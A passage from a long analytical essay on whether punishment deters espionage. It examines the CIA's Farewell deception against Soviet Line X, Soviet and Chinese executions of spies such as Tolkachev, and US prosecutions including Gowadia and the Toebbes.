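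Weiss thought the plan would work even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet engineers would then distrust everything Line X had stolen. Unlike an agent's prison sentence, doctored goods directly reduce what the state gains from stealing. Suppose that a genuine stolen item is worth *v* to the buyer, that a doctored one does damage *L*, and that the buyer cannot tell them apart. If a fraction *q* of the items are doctored, stealing pays on average only when

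(1 − *q*) × *v* > *q* × *L*.

If a doctored item does nine times as much harm as a genuine one does good, doctoring one item in ten cancels the benefit of the other nine.

The evidence that the operation took place is much better than the evidence about what it achieved:

| Claim | Main source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA fed altered products to Line X | Weiss, who proposed it, and an earlier report in *Aviation Week* | Well supported |
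| Misleading information on stealth and space defence went to Soviet collectors | Weiss | Plausible, but its effect is unknown |
| Bad chips, turbines and factory plans disrupted Soviet equipment and plants | Weiss | Plausible, but rests largely on one insider |
| The Soviet space shuttle followed a design that NASA had rejected | Weiss, citing a conversation with NASA's head | Hearsay |
| Sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline | The memoir of Thomas Reed, a former official | Disputed and poorly supported |

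Accounts also conflict over whether Moscow detected the programme. Weiss says nobody ever did. Oleson repeats later claims that the Soviets realised they had stolen bad technology, and that the discovery delayed the work of thousands of technicians. If Weiss is right, the operation cannot have spread the distrust he hoped for.

### The Siberian pipeline

The pipeline story became famous in 2004, when Reed, who had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, told it in his memoir and William Safire told it in a newspaper column that the Taipei Times (2004) carried. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) quotes Reed's account, in which the KGB sent someone to steal pipeline software from a Canadian supplier. According to Reed, American intelligence, with Canadian help, altered the program so that it would run normally for a while and then raise the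 pressure beyond what the welds could bear. He claimed the result was the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space.

Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, had found no primary source for the explosion and relied largely on Reed's memory. Weiss's 1996 article mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, but no software or explosion. Oleson quotes the scholar Thomas Rid, who found no press reports from 1982 to confirm Reed's account, although reports of other Soviet pipeline accidents appeared in those years. An Inside Story review of Rid's book adds that, according to technology experts, such sabotage would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of the time.

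Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region of Siberia, says an explosion did occur in April 1982. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he blames builders who had failed to weigh down a pipe in marshy ground. The pipe rose to the surface, expanded during the warm day and snapped in the cold night. He says nobody was hurt, repairs took a day, and the line did not carry gas to Western Europe.

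As a KGB veteran, Pchelintsev had a motive to deny an American success, but the timing also counts against Reed's account. Weiss proposed the operation in January 1982, and Reed said the software was meant to run for four or five months before it failed, which rules out the April explosion. An explosion in the autumn would fit, but Pchelintsev knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year. Without better evidence, the pipeline explosion should not count among the operation's results.

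### Tighter export controls

Export controls had begun before Vetrov's disclosures; in 1974 President Nixon barred the sale of the most powerful computers to Communist countries. After the Farewell files arrived, the CIA set up a centre to track technology losses, and a presidential directive of January 1983 made preventing them a priority. The United States and its allies also lengthened their common list of restricted exports, enforced it more strictly and screened visiting Soviet scientists more carefully. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the FBI thought officials were overstating the losses, while universities and companies resisted new limits on their foreign contacts.

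Export controls made collection harder but did not stop it. When Western governments restricted sales of the silicon used in chips, Soviet buyers turned to smuggling. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took the large share of unmet Soviet collection requests as a sign that controls and counterintelligence were working. Yet the number of requests was growing by about 15 per cent a year, and the report estimated that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

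Weiss cites a much larger gap. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had never built its own supercomputer. Weiss attributes part of the gap to Nixon's restrictions, but Soviet weaknesses must also have contributed, because even a stolen chip was becoming too complex to copy easily.

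### Expulsions and a handful of trials

Casey sent his deputy to warn allied governments about Line X, and Weiss writes that this led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983. Oleson writes that other countries expelled another 150 Line X officers over the following year and that the KGB recalled 200 more. These figures are hard to accept as they stand, because with the French expulsions they total almost 400, and Line X had only about 300 officers abroad. According to the 1985 report, 25 countries expelled a total of 141 Soviets of all kinds in 1983.

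Very few people stood trial. Oleson names Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer who had spied for the KGB for ten years, and Manfred Rotsch, head of the planning department at a West German aircraft manufacturer. He also credits Vetrov's information with the arrests of Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who had worked for the GRU, and Gerhardt's Soviet controller, though his sourcing for this is thin. Even including Gerhardt, that is three agents, compared with more than 100 leads.

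Several things probably kept the number down. Host governments could only expel officers who had diplomatic immunity. A lead in a stolen file might identify an agent without proving anything in court, as the FBI had found with the Venona telegrams. Arrests would also have closed the channels the CIA was using to pass doctored goods, so for a time the United States had more to gain by leaving Soviet agents in place than by punishing them. Oleson reports that Weiss told the FBI it could move against Line X's sources only after the deception had served its purpose.

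The DST's chief, Yves Bonnet, planned to have *Le Monde* publish the Farewell story as a deterrent, warning that Soviet intelligence could no longer operate in France with impunity. French television leaked the story first. Mitterrand apparently took the leaks as an attempt to embarrass him, and Bonnet lost his job in 1985.

### Whether Soviet collection recovered

Weiss concluded that the heart of Soviet technology collection crumbled and "would not recover". He may be right about Line X in Western Europe, because Paris had been one of its largest stations before the expulsions and training new scientific officers takes time. But Weiss concedes that some GRU officers escaped exposure, and in several industries the GRU had been the more productive service. East European services, which had supplied about half of Line X's material, also remained, as did private traders like Mueller, who had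 no diplomatic post to lose.

The KGB and the GRU both stepped up their efforts in the early 1980s, and the number of requests that collectors met each year rose by about half. These findings from the 1985 report seem to contradict Weiss, but the report does not separate the years before the expulsions from those after them, so the increase may have come mostly before 1983.

Evidence from later in the decade is clearer. In 1991 Bulgaria's new defence minister, Dimitar Loudjev, discovered more than 200 Bulgarian companies abroad that the country's former rulers had set up to steal Western technology. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they did so at the KGB's request in the late 1980s, several years after the supposed collapse. The magazine also describes Russian businessmen who still worked part-time for the new foreign intelligence service in the 1990s, but it relies heavily on former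 officials and does not say how much technology the businessmen obtained.

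## Executions in the Soviet Union and China, and the volunteers who kept coming

While Soviet officers collected technology in the West, some Soviet citizens gave their own country's military secrets to the United States, risking a harsher penalty than most Western spies faced. In September 1986 the KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, told the Soviet leadership that the punishment for espionage was "execution or 15 years" and that the state had executed the radar engineer Adolf Tolkachev the day before. The exchange appears in the National Security Archive's *Soviet Politburo Discussed CIA Billion Dollar Spy Adolf Tolkachev* (2016).

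Four of the most valuable American agents in the Soviet Union, all later executed by the Soviets, were walk-ins, people who offer their services before any recruiter approaches them. They volunteered despite the threat of severe punishment, which suggests that such punishment does not reliably deter spies.

| Agent | Position | First approach | Main motive | How the KGB found him | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
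| Pyotr Popov | GRU officer in Vienna and East Germany | January 1953 | Resentment of the GRU | Disputed | 1960 |
| Oleg Penkovsky | GRU colonel with access to missile data | 1960 | Stalled career and hostility to the regime | Unclear | 16 May 1963 |
| Dmitri Polyakov | GRU officer, a general from 1974 | 1961, or 1959 in some accounts | Distrust of the Soviet leadership | American traitors named him | 15 March 1988 |
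| Adolf Tolkachev | Radar designer in Moscow | January 1977 | Anger at the regime, which had persecuted his wife's parents | American traitors named him | 24 September 1986 |

### Three officers of military intelligence

On New Year's Day 1953, Popov handed a letter offering his services to an American vice consul who was getting into his car in Vienna. He reported to the CIA from inside the GRU for nearly six years. *The Conformist Who Failed* (2022), a declassified CIA study, quotes his complaint that the GRU treated an officer who failed an assignment almost as a traitor. When a transfer to East Germany cut him off from the CIA in 1955, he took another large risk to get back in touch, knocking on the hotel-room door of a British officer he had never met and asking for help.

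The GRU recalled Popov to Moscow in November 1958, and accounts differ over what gave him away. Another declassified history, the CIA's *Popov* (2022), says a CIA officer mistakenly mailed a letter to Popov's home in January 1959, and the KGB recovered it from the mailbox. The Wilson Center's *A New Twist in the Old Case* argues that the KGB had identified him earlier, based on the career record of a KGB spy-catcher who took over a department working closely with Popov in September 1957 and left it days before the recall. The dates fit this account, but they don't prove why the KGB moved the spy-catcher.

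Gateway to Russia's *How a Soviet military intelligence officer became the first CIA double agent* dates Popov's arrest to 18 February 1959, at a station where he was carrying a ticket to Helsinki. The KGB kept the arrest secret and sent him, wearing a microphone, to meet CIA officers. He apparently cooperated in the hope of a light sentence, but he also slipped the Americans a note saying that the KGB controlled him. A court sentenced him to death anyway. The KGB had used Popov to deceive the CIA for months instead of making an example of him, so his arrest could not deter anyone who did not know about it.

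Penkovsky volunteered in 1960, the year the Soviet Union executed Popov. As a colonel in the same service, he may well have known about the case. He gave letters to several Western visitors before one of them, the British businessman Greville Wynne, put him in touch with Western intelligence. For a little over a year he supplied the CIA and British intelligence with secrets, including missile data that helped the United States during the Cuban missile crisis. InsideHook's *Russian Spy Played Key Role in Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that the CIA still does not know what exposed him. This time the Soviet Union tried its spy in public, in May 1963, and shot him within days.

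Other GRU officers were the people that execution was most likely to deter. Polyakov was already working for the Americans when his colleague died, and he remained useful to them until 1980. *Death of The Perfect Spy* (Shannon, 1994) reports that he identified Frank Bossard and Jack Dunlap, two of Moscow's paid agents in the West. After becoming a general, he also obtained a list, several inches thick, of the Western military technology that Soviet spies wanted. American officials therefore had evidence of the collection effort from both Polyakov and Vetrov.

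Polyakov accepted no more than $3,000 a year, mostly as power tools, fishing gear and shotguns. When a CIA officer asked what would happen if the Soviets discovered his spying, he said he would end up in a common, unmarked grave. Sandy Grimes, who worked on his case, recalls in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Sandy Grimes* (1998) that Polyakov took risks only when he thought the information justified them, and knew better than the CIA how to operate in Moscow. He responded to the danger by reducing his chance of capture, as Vetrov later did, but he kept spying.

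### Tolkachev's seven approaches

In January 1977 a man approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station, asked in English whether he was American, and left a note on his car seat. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a history based on CIA files, describes how the man kept trying after headquarters refused to reply. He returned twice in February and once in May, when he banged on the chief's car. In December he passed a letter containing two pages about a Soviet aircraft's electronics. In February 1978 he gave most of his telephone number in a note, then stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood that showed the missing digits. On 1 March, at his seventh approach, he gave his name and said that he would give up if this one failed.

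The CIA had good reason to be cautious, because the KGB often sent false volunteers to expose American officers, whom the Soviet government could then expel. By early 1978 the Soviets had just expelled an American official, and the CIA had sent two officers home the year before after their cases went wrong. Headquarters did not want to lose another. The risk of an expulsion helped deter the CIA from meeting Tolkachev for more than a year, during which he kept trying to make contact even though he could be executed for it.

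Tolkachev's hostility to the regime stemmed from an earlier wave of executions. The Soviet state had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labour camp. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Billion Dollar Spy*, told NPR that Tolkachev had inherited his wife's rage. *America's Soviet Sweetheart* (Murphy, 2015) calls Hoffman's book the definitive account.

He first thought of posting anti-government leaflets or contacting dissidents. But he held a top-secret clearance and expected the authorities to isolate or kill him at the slightest suspicion. Partly because open dissent was dangerous, he turned to espionage, which could do the Soviet state far more harm.

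Concern for his family, more than the danger to himself, did hold him back for a while. In 1979 he wrote that he had decided to help the Americans five or six years earlier, but had waited for his son to grow up because his family would suffer if the authorities caught him. That would mean a delay of about three years, which is the clearest sign of deterrence in the case.

Tolkachev repeatedly asked the CIA for a suicide pill. When the agency's director refused, Tolkachev wrote him a letter saying that the institute's library recorded every secret document he borrowed, so a leak investigation would quickly lead to him. He had obtained a pill by the spring of 1983, when security staff began investigating a possible leak about a targeting system he had described to the CIA a month earlier. He burned what he could of his spying equipment and, for several days, put the pill under his tongue whenever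 his boss summoned him.

He also stopped photographing documents. The death penalty had applied throughout his six years of contact with the CIA, but he paused because his chance of capture had suddenly risen. By April 1984 he had resumed photography with miniature cameras and was asking for his larger one back.

The CIA agreed to pay him as much as the American president earned, and by the end of 1983 it held more than $1 million for him. Royden thinks he wanted the money mainly as proof that the agency valued his work, although he did buy a car and a country house.

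Tolkachev's information covered radars, missiles and the electronics of new aircraft. American military officials estimated in 1979 that it had saved them up to five years of research, and the US Air Force reversed its plans for a fighter's electronics because of it. Executing him could not shorten the time that the information stayed useful. According to a 1980 CIA memorandum, it would keep its value for at least eight to ten years even if the Soviets discovered the leak, because they would need that long to design and deploy replacements.

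Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, has argued that the whole Tolkachev case was a KGB hoax. The Politburo transcript makes that very unlikely, because in it Chebrikov privately told the country's leaders that Tolkachev had given the enemy very important military-technical secrets.

### How building passes affected his output

Changes in the document rules at Tolkachev's institute affected his output more visibly than the death penalty did. At first, staff could borrow as many secret documents as they liked if they returned them the same day. Tolkachev took them home at lunchtime and photographed them with a camera clamped to a chair. In December 1979 the institute began requiring borrowers to leave their building passes at the library, so he could no longer take the papers out. It dropped the rule two months later, after women on the staff complained that they could not go out to shop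 at lunch.

| Period | Rule | What Tolkachev delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1979 | Return documents the same day | More than 150 rolls of film over two meetings |
| December 1979 to February 1980 | Leave building pass at the library | Film in four miniature cameras |
| From February 1980 | Earlier rule restored | Almost 200 rolls at one meeting in June |
| From late 1981 | Pass required again | Several rolls in December, more than a dozen in February 1982 |
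| From late 1982 | Hand in a new type of pass on leaving the building | More than a dozen rolls at each of two meetings in spring 1983 |

The four miniature cameras held about 100 frames each, or roughly 400 pictures in total. If an ordinary roll held 36 frames, the 150 rolls from autumn 1979 contained about 5,400. The later figures are harder to interpret because the CIA was also holding fewer meetings and urging him to be careful. But the collapse and recovery of his output in early 1980 took only about six months, and the penalty for espionage didn't change in that time.

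The rules did not stop him completely. He got his pass back by telling library staff that his boss was reading the documents he had borrowed, then carried the papers home. The CIA also forged a building pass for him, but he used it successfully only once before a new design made it useless in December 1982.

### Howard, Ames and Hanssen

Tolkachev met CIA officers more than 20 times without the KGB catching him. Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had trained to take over the case, probably betrayed him. The agency dismissed Howard in 1983 after a security review, and he reportedly contacted the KGB in Austria the following year. Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer who volunteered to the KGB in 1985, also supplied Tolkachev's name.

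On 13 June 1985 the KGB seized a CIA officer who had come to meet Tolkachev. They released him in less than three hours, and he left the country the next week. Tolkachev was already under arrest or soon would be. He could not reach his suicide pill, according to a review of Hoffman's book in The Cipher Brief.

Shannon reports that Ames took $2.5 million from the KGB and that Moscow is believed to have executed at least ten of the people he exposed. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), and a court sentenced him to life in prison. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who also spied for Moscow, betrayed some of the same people. The Espionage History Archive's *Washington's GRU General* (2016) attributes the KGB's arrest of Polyakov in 1986 to leads from both men. Executed Today's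 *1988* also blames both for the death of Valery Martynov, a KGB officer in Washington who began helping the Americans in 1982.

The KGB caught these agents through its own sources inside American agencies. The executions that followed were poorly suited to deterring others. The Soviet press did not report Polyakov's death until January 1990, nearly two years after it happened. Polyakov was already dead when President Reagan asked for him to be pardoned or exchanged. When Ames's spying became public, potential volunteers also learned that the CIA might fail to protect them, which may have frightened them more than a death penalty they already knew about.

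### China's executions and the CIA's losses

China broke up much of the CIA's network there between late 2010 and 2012. American press accounts, based largely on unnamed officials, put the number of agents killed at from a dozen to about thirty. One account describes a man being executed in the courtyard of a government building in front of his colleagues. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but if it is true, the execution was meant to frighten other officials.

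American investigators disagreed about what had exposed the network, and more than one of their explanations may be right. Some suspected a traitor and focused on Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer. Lee pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give China defence information and received a 19-year sentence, but his case did not establish that he had exposed the network. Others blamed an insecure internet system the CIA used to communicate with its agents, or careless meetings that Chinese surveillance teams could observe.

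Executions did not end the selling of secrets in China. In 2016 state television announced a death sentence for Huang Yu, a computer technician who had sold about 150,000 documents after contacting a foreign service online. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced another for a former engineer surnamed Liu, who had copied files from his research institute and offered them abroad. According to the Chinese accounts, both men had volunteered. Huang began spying before the CIA's losses, so only Liu's case is evidence of how people behaved afterwards.

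A third case was announced on 23 November 2026. AP's *China sentences an official to death for spying and leaking national secrets* (2026) reports that an official surnamed Ma met a foreign intelligence operative known as "Kailin" while working abroad. Kailin claimed to be interested in learning Chinese and later introduced Ma to a colleague, who threatened to report Ma's earlier disclosures to the Chinese authorities unless he cooperated. Ma eventually supplied 35 state secrets for more than 1 million yuan, about $150,000. The Straits Times' *China sentences official to death for spying for foreign power* (2026) adds that he used a dedicated laptop to pass on the material.

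The account comes from a publisher linked to China's state secrets administration, which has an interest in portraying foreign services as ruthless. But the threat it describes would gain force from a severe penalty. Suppose that an official who has already said too much sees a probability *r* of punishment if he refuses to cooperate and a lower probability *c* if he agrees. Refusing then increases his expected punishment by

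(*r* − *c*) × *F*.

If *r* is 80 per cent and *c* is 30 per cent, the difference is half of *F*, so doubling the penalty doubles the pressure to keep spying. The penalty should also discourage him from disclosing anything in the first place, but only if he recognises that a friendly conversation has become espionage.

### People who never made contact

Executions may still have deterred many potential spies who do not appear in intelligence records. Tolkachev's delay makes this plausible, since a slightly more cautious person might never have volunteered.

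Besides fear of execution, would-be spies faced the difficulty of reaching a foreign intelligence service. Popov and Polyakov first volunteered while serving abroad, and Penkovsky could meet his handlers on official trips to the West. Tolkachev had no such opportunities and spent hours wandering Moscow looking for diplomatic cars. An engineer in a closed city, where foreigners could not go, had even less chance of meeting an American. Officers posted abroad faced the same death penalty as engineers at home, so the penalty alone cannot explain why so many known agents came from the small group with foreign contacts. Those officers were also less likely to be caught, because they could meet the CIA beyond the reach of the KGB's Moscow surveillance teams.

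American caution also limited the number of volunteers who became spies. If Tolkachev had given up after his sixth approach, he would have looked to outsiders like another engineer deterred by the death penalty. The CIA's records may include other volunteers it ignored because it suspected a KGB trap.

The internet has made it easier for volunteers to make first contact. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the CIA published instructions and videos in Russian explaining how to reach it securely, and it later did the same in Mandarin. AP reports that the five most-viewed videos on the agency's YouTube channel are recruitment advertisements in Mandarin. CIA officials have said the campaign is working, but they have not published how many people came forward or how valuable their information was. The viewing figures are weak evidence, because China blocks YouTube and many viewers may be curious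 people elsewhere.

Beijing has responded with its own publicity. The Ministry of State Security uses social media, films and comics to warn about foreign spies, and the authorities offer cash rewards for tips. The notice about Ma urged officials to strengthen their loyalty to the Communist Party and guard against recruiters who use emotional ties, money and threats. It did not name the foreign country, give the date of the sentence or say whether the state had already executed him.

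## American prosecutions over stealth, missile and submarine secrets

The United States has executed nobody for espionage since the Rosenbergs. People who stole secrets about satellites, missiles, stealth aircraft and submarines have instead gone to prison, for terms from a few years to life.

| Defendant and year of arrest | Technology | Buyer | Route of detection | Did secrets reach the buyer? | Sentence | Time served |
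|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Boyce, 1977 | Spy satellites | Soviet Union | Lee's arrest in Mexico | Yes | 40 years | About 24 years |
| Andrew Daulton Lee, 1977 | Spy satellites | Soviet Union | Mexican police, by chance | Yes | Life | About 21 years |
| William Bell, 1981 | Radar and stealth | Poland | Reportedly a Polish defector | Yes | 8 years | No more than 8 years |
| Marian Zacharski, 1981 | Radar and stealth | Poland, his employer | Bell's cooperation | Yes | Life | 4 years, then an exchange |
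| James Harper, 1983 | Minuteman missile defences | Poland | Source in Polish intelligence | Yes | Life | At least 10 years |
| Thomas Cavanagh, 1984 | Stealth bomber | Soviet Union, he thought | FBI sting | No | Life | At least 10 years |
| Chi Mak, 2005 | Quiet naval propulsion | China | FBI surveillance | Disputed; the FBI stopped the last disc | 24 years 5 months | Died in prison after 17 years |
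| Noshir Gowadia, 2005 | Stealthy missile exhaust | China | His own marketing, then customs searches | Yes | 32 years | Still in prison |
| Jonathan Toebbe, 2021 | Submarine reactors | Brazil, he thought | Tip from Brazil, then a sting | Only a sample | 19 years 4 months | Still in prison |
| Diana Toebbe, 2021 | Submarine reactors | Brazil, she thought | Tip from Brazil, then a sting | Only a sample | 21 years 10 months | Still in prison |

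Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987, but prisoners serving life for earlier crimes could apply for it after ten years. Lee served about 21 years of his life sentence, which anyone judging the risk from the headlines would have thought heavier than Gowadia's 32 years. Gowadia will have served more than 26 years if he leaves prison on 1 February 2032, the release date that War History Online gives.

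### Satellites, radar and the first stealth sting

Boyce, a young clerk at the Californian defence contractor TRW, worked in a vault that handled secret messages about spy satellites. His friend Lee, a drug dealer, carried the material to the Soviet embassy in Mexico City. The FBI had not been looking for either man when Mexican police seized Lee outside the embassy in January 1977 and found film of secret documents on him.

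Zacharski, the Polish officer who bought the radar reports from Bell, lived in the same apartment complex as him and worked for a Polish machinery company. When the FBI confronted Bell in 1981, he confessed and wore a hidden recorder to a meeting with Zacharski. Bell's cooperation helped him get a much shorter sentence than Gold, who had also cooperated, received in 1950.

Because Zacharski's cover was a company job, he had no diplomatic immunity and stood trial. He is one of the few intelligence officers an American court has sentenced to life in prison. In June 1985 the United States released him and three other Eastern bloc agents on a bridge between West Berlin and Potsdam, in exchange for about 25 people held in the East. His conviction did not end his career in Poland. In 1994 the Polish government put him in charge of its civilian intelligence service, though American protests soon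 forced him out.

Harper sold documents on the defence of Minuteman missiles to Polish intelligence for about $250,000. His girlfriend, a secretary at a Californian contractor, had taken them from work. In 1981 he approached the CIA anonymously through a lawyer and offered to become a double agent in return for immunity. The government refused, and the FBI later identified him with help from a source in Polish intelligence. Like some of the spies in Project Slammer, he found no safe way to come forward.

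Cavanagh was an engineer at Northrop, the company developing the stealth bomber, and was deep in debt. In late 1984 he telephoned Soviet diplomatic offices to offer his services. He met only FBI agents posing as Soviet officers, who arrested him after he handed over documents for $25,000. He received a life sentence even though no secrets reached a foreign government, while Bell, whose reports had reached Poland, received eight years.

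### Two arrests in October 2005

Gowadia had far more to sell than Cavanagh. He worked at Northrop from about 1968 to 1986 and helped design the B-2 bomber's propulsion system, which had to hide the heat of its engines. He then did classified work as a contractor until the government ended his clearance in 1997. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information* describes six trips he made to China between July 2003 and June 2005. There he designed and helped test an exhaust nozzle that would make a Chinese cruise missile harder for heat-seeking missiles to detect. He also predicted for his clients how the modified missile would perform against the AIM-9, an American air-to-air missile, according to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Gowadia* (2014).

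The Justice Department said China paid Gowadia at least $110,000. Kidwell, in *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case*, a history by the US Air Force's investigators, puts the total at about $2 million for the missile work and other secrets. The higher figure appears to cover more customers, since Gowadia also offered classified information to people in Switzerland, Germany and Israel. Kidwell writes that Gowadia drew suspicion by marketing his consulting firm too aggressively.

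#### What customs officers found

*United States v. Gowadia* (Gillmor, 2009), a ruling on whether evidence was admissible, shows how long the authorities watched Gowadia before they acted. In August 2003 he landed in Honolulu with $15,000 in cash and told customs inspectors that he had gone to China to buy an antique desk but had returned without one.

By March 2004 the FBI was investigating Gowadia for selling stealth technology. The next month a furniture container he had shipped from Singapore arrived in Hawaii. Customs officers used an automatic system that scored cargo for risk, and treated any score above 100 as high. The container scored 744, partly because Gowadia had no record of earlier shipments. An X-ray showed a dense object among the furniture. It was a box of documents about hiding aircraft from infrared sensors.

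On 19 April inspectors stopped Gowadia at the departure gate, copied the papers in his hand luggage, returned the originals and let him board. Within three days an Air Force specialist judged that the papers contained secret information. Inspectors searched him at the gate again in June, which made him angry, and again let him fly.

Gowadia continued working for China until June 2005. The FBI probably wanted a stronger case before arresting him, but the delay gave his Chinese clients another year of help. It also complicates the argument that a higher chance of capture deters spies. Gowadia should have realized he was in danger when he was searched twice at an airport, but he kept his papers and caught his flight both times, so he may have concluded that the inspectors had found nothing wrong. A search with no visible consequence could lower a spy's estimate of *p* instead of raising it.

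Agents searched Noshir Gowadia's house in Maui on 13 October 2005 and took about 500 pounds of evidence. According to Midpage's *United States v. Noshir Gowadia*, he repeatedly returned for interviews over the next twelve days and wrote long statements, even though agents had told him he was free to leave. They arrested him on 26 October. He later tried to have the statements thrown out, but an appeals court ruled in 2014 that he had given them voluntarily.

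#### What the sentence was meant to do

A jury convicted Gowadia on 14 of 17 counts in August 2010, and the judge sentenced him in January 2011, more than five years after his arrest. The head of the Justice Department's national security division said the prosecution should warn anyone else tempted to sell military secrets. Odisha TV reported that prosecutor Ken Sorenson told reporters he was a little disappointed because a life sentence would have sent the best message.

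A life sentence would probably not have been a stronger deterrent than the 32 years Gowadia received. He was 66 at sentencing and will be about 87 on his scheduled release date. For a man of that age, the two sentences are nearly the same punishment, and an engineer willing to risk 32 years in prison would probably risk a life sentence too.

The long prison term is easier to justify as incapacitation. Gowadia knows how the B-2 hides its heat, and the aircraft is still in service. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Jailed Indian Genius Forgotten in the B-2 Bomber’s Success Against Iran* notes that he was in prison when B-2s bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Unlike most convicted spies, he could still have had something to sell two decades after his arrest. But imprisoning him cannot recover the nozzle design, and China could go on improving it without him.

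#### Chi Mak

The FBI arrested Chi Mak, an engineer at a Californian company that made electrical systems for warships, two days after it arrested Gowadia. Agents had been listening in on Mak's home and searching his rubbish, and had found torn-up lists, in Chinese, of the military technologies he was supposed to collect. They arrested him when his brother was about to fly to China with an encrypted disc containing data on a quiet electric drive for ships.

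Prosecutors said Mak had been supplying China for more than twenty years, which he denied. The documents on the disc were not classified, so prosecutors relied on export-control law and on his failure to register as a Chinese agent. He was still sentenced to more than 24 years in prison, three times Bell's sentence for selling classified reports. Through papers from Mak's home, investigators found Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer who was later sentenced to more than 15 years.

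The judge who sentenced Mak in 2008 hoped that a long prison term would deter China from sending agents to steal military secrets. That is much more ambitious than deterring other engineers, because the sentence punished Mak and not the Chinese government.

### The Toebbes' offer to Brazil

Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy nuclear engineer who worked on the reactors of Virginia-class submarines, smuggled out documents a few pages at a time over several years. His wife, Diana, taught humanities at a school in Annapolis and had no access to secrets herself.

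In 2019 the couple discussed in encrypted messages where to sell the secrets. He apparently thought it wrong to approach an adversary such as Russia or China, and had doubts even about a friendlier buyer. She had no such doubts, and wrote that she felt "no loyalty to abstractions". NZ Herald, carrying a New York Times investigation, quotes the messages and identifies the country they chose as Brazil, which had been trying to build a nuclear submarine since 1978, could afford the price and was on good terms with Washington.

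On 1 April 2020 Jonathan mailed a sample of secret reactor data to Brazil's military intelligence agency, with instructions for buying more. Brazilian officials gave the package to the FBI's representative in the country. In December an FBI agent posing as a Brazilian official began writing to him.

Jonathan objected to leaving material at a place his contact had chosen, and wrote that he had to consider that the contact might not be who he hoped. To reassure him, the agent told him to look for a signal in the window of a Brazilian government building in Washington over a holiday weekend in May 2021. Brazil must have helped arrange it. Jonathan saw the signal and agreed to a delivery.

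The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and spouse arrested on espionage-related charges* (2021) and the later appeal ruling, by Niemeyer (2023), in *United States v. Diana Toebbe*, give the sequence that followed:

- On 8 June 2021 the FBI sent Jonathan $10,000 in cryptocurrency as a sign of good faith.
- On 26 June he hid a memory card inside half a peanut butter sandwich in a West Virginia park while Diana kept watch. The FBI paid $20,000 for the key to decrypt it.
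- On 31 July the couple left a message in Pennsylvania offering 51 packages of information for $5 million.
- On 28 August he left another card in Virginia, in a chewing-gum packet, and received $70,000.
- On 9 October FBI agents arrested both of them in West Virginia after a fourth delivery.

The couple knew they might be caught, so they set aside cash and passports to flee and agreed on a cover story about a bitcoin algorithm to protect Diana. Like Polyakov and Vetrov, they took precautions against the danger and kept spying.

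Brazil's decision is the clearest case here of a state refusing strategic secrets it was offered. A senior Brazilian official attributed it to the countries' partnership and to friendly relations between their intelligence services. Getting caught as a buyer would have put intelligence sharing with Washington at risk. Brazil's reasons for refusing were therefore diplomatic and unrelated to the length of American prison sentences. Russia or China would have had much less to lose, so Jonathan's scruples led him to approach the kind of country most likely to report him.

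### Why the judge rejected three years

In February 2022 the Toebbes pleaded guilty under agreements that would have set Jonathan's sentence at about 12 to 17 years and capped Diana's at three. LAist reports that prosecutors defended his proposed term as one of the most significant in modern times under the Atomic Energy Act. They described Diana as a lookout with a limited role.

Judge Gina Groh rejected the plea agreements in August. She called three years "strikingly deficient" for an active member of the conspiracy, and relied on a Navy vice admiral's statement that an enemy could use the information to harm or disable submarines. The couple withdrew their pleas and made new agreements. Diana's new agreement capped her sentence at the bottom of the federal sentencing guidelines range, which Groh would calculate.

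The guidelines turn the facts of a crime into an offence level, and each level corresponds to a range of months. The lawyers started from a level of 37 and expected Groh to subtract three for Diana's cooperation and three more for accepting responsibility:

37 − 3 − 3 = 31, or 108 to 135 months.

Then the probation officer learned that jail staff had intercepted two letters from Diana to her husband. In them she urged him to tell the authorities that she had known nothing. Groh added two levels for obstructing justice and refused both reductions:

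37 + 2 = 39, or 262 to 327 months.

In November 2022 Groh sentenced Diana to 21 years and 10 months. Jonathan, who had taken the documents, received a shorter sentence of 19 years and 4 months because he had accepted responsibility. Courthouse News' *Judge hands stronger than expected sentences to Maryland couple in espionage case* reports that this was two years more than the government had recommended for him. Groh thought Diana had been "driving the bus". Prosecutors disagreed and still recommended three years for her.

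Diana's lawyer had argued that she was being singled out, citing a Defense Department study in which most espionage defendants since 1990 received less than ten years. Groh replied that those cases were very different. Diana had also given the FBI five hours of interviews. The FBI considered this help significant, and its specialists had not been able to question both partners in a husband-and-wife spying case for at least ten years. Groh found the help unremarkable and did not reward it. Gold's cooperation had also brought little reward in court.

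Groh based the length of the sentence mostly on incapacitation. She worried that the couple had hidden more material to sell after their release, although the FBI had looked and found no sign of any. After two decades, she said, whatever they still had would be out of date. Diana appealed, but the Fourth Circuit dismissed the case in October 2023 because her agreement had waived the right to challenge the sentence. With full credit for good behaviour, she would serve about 18½ years.

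### What stings add

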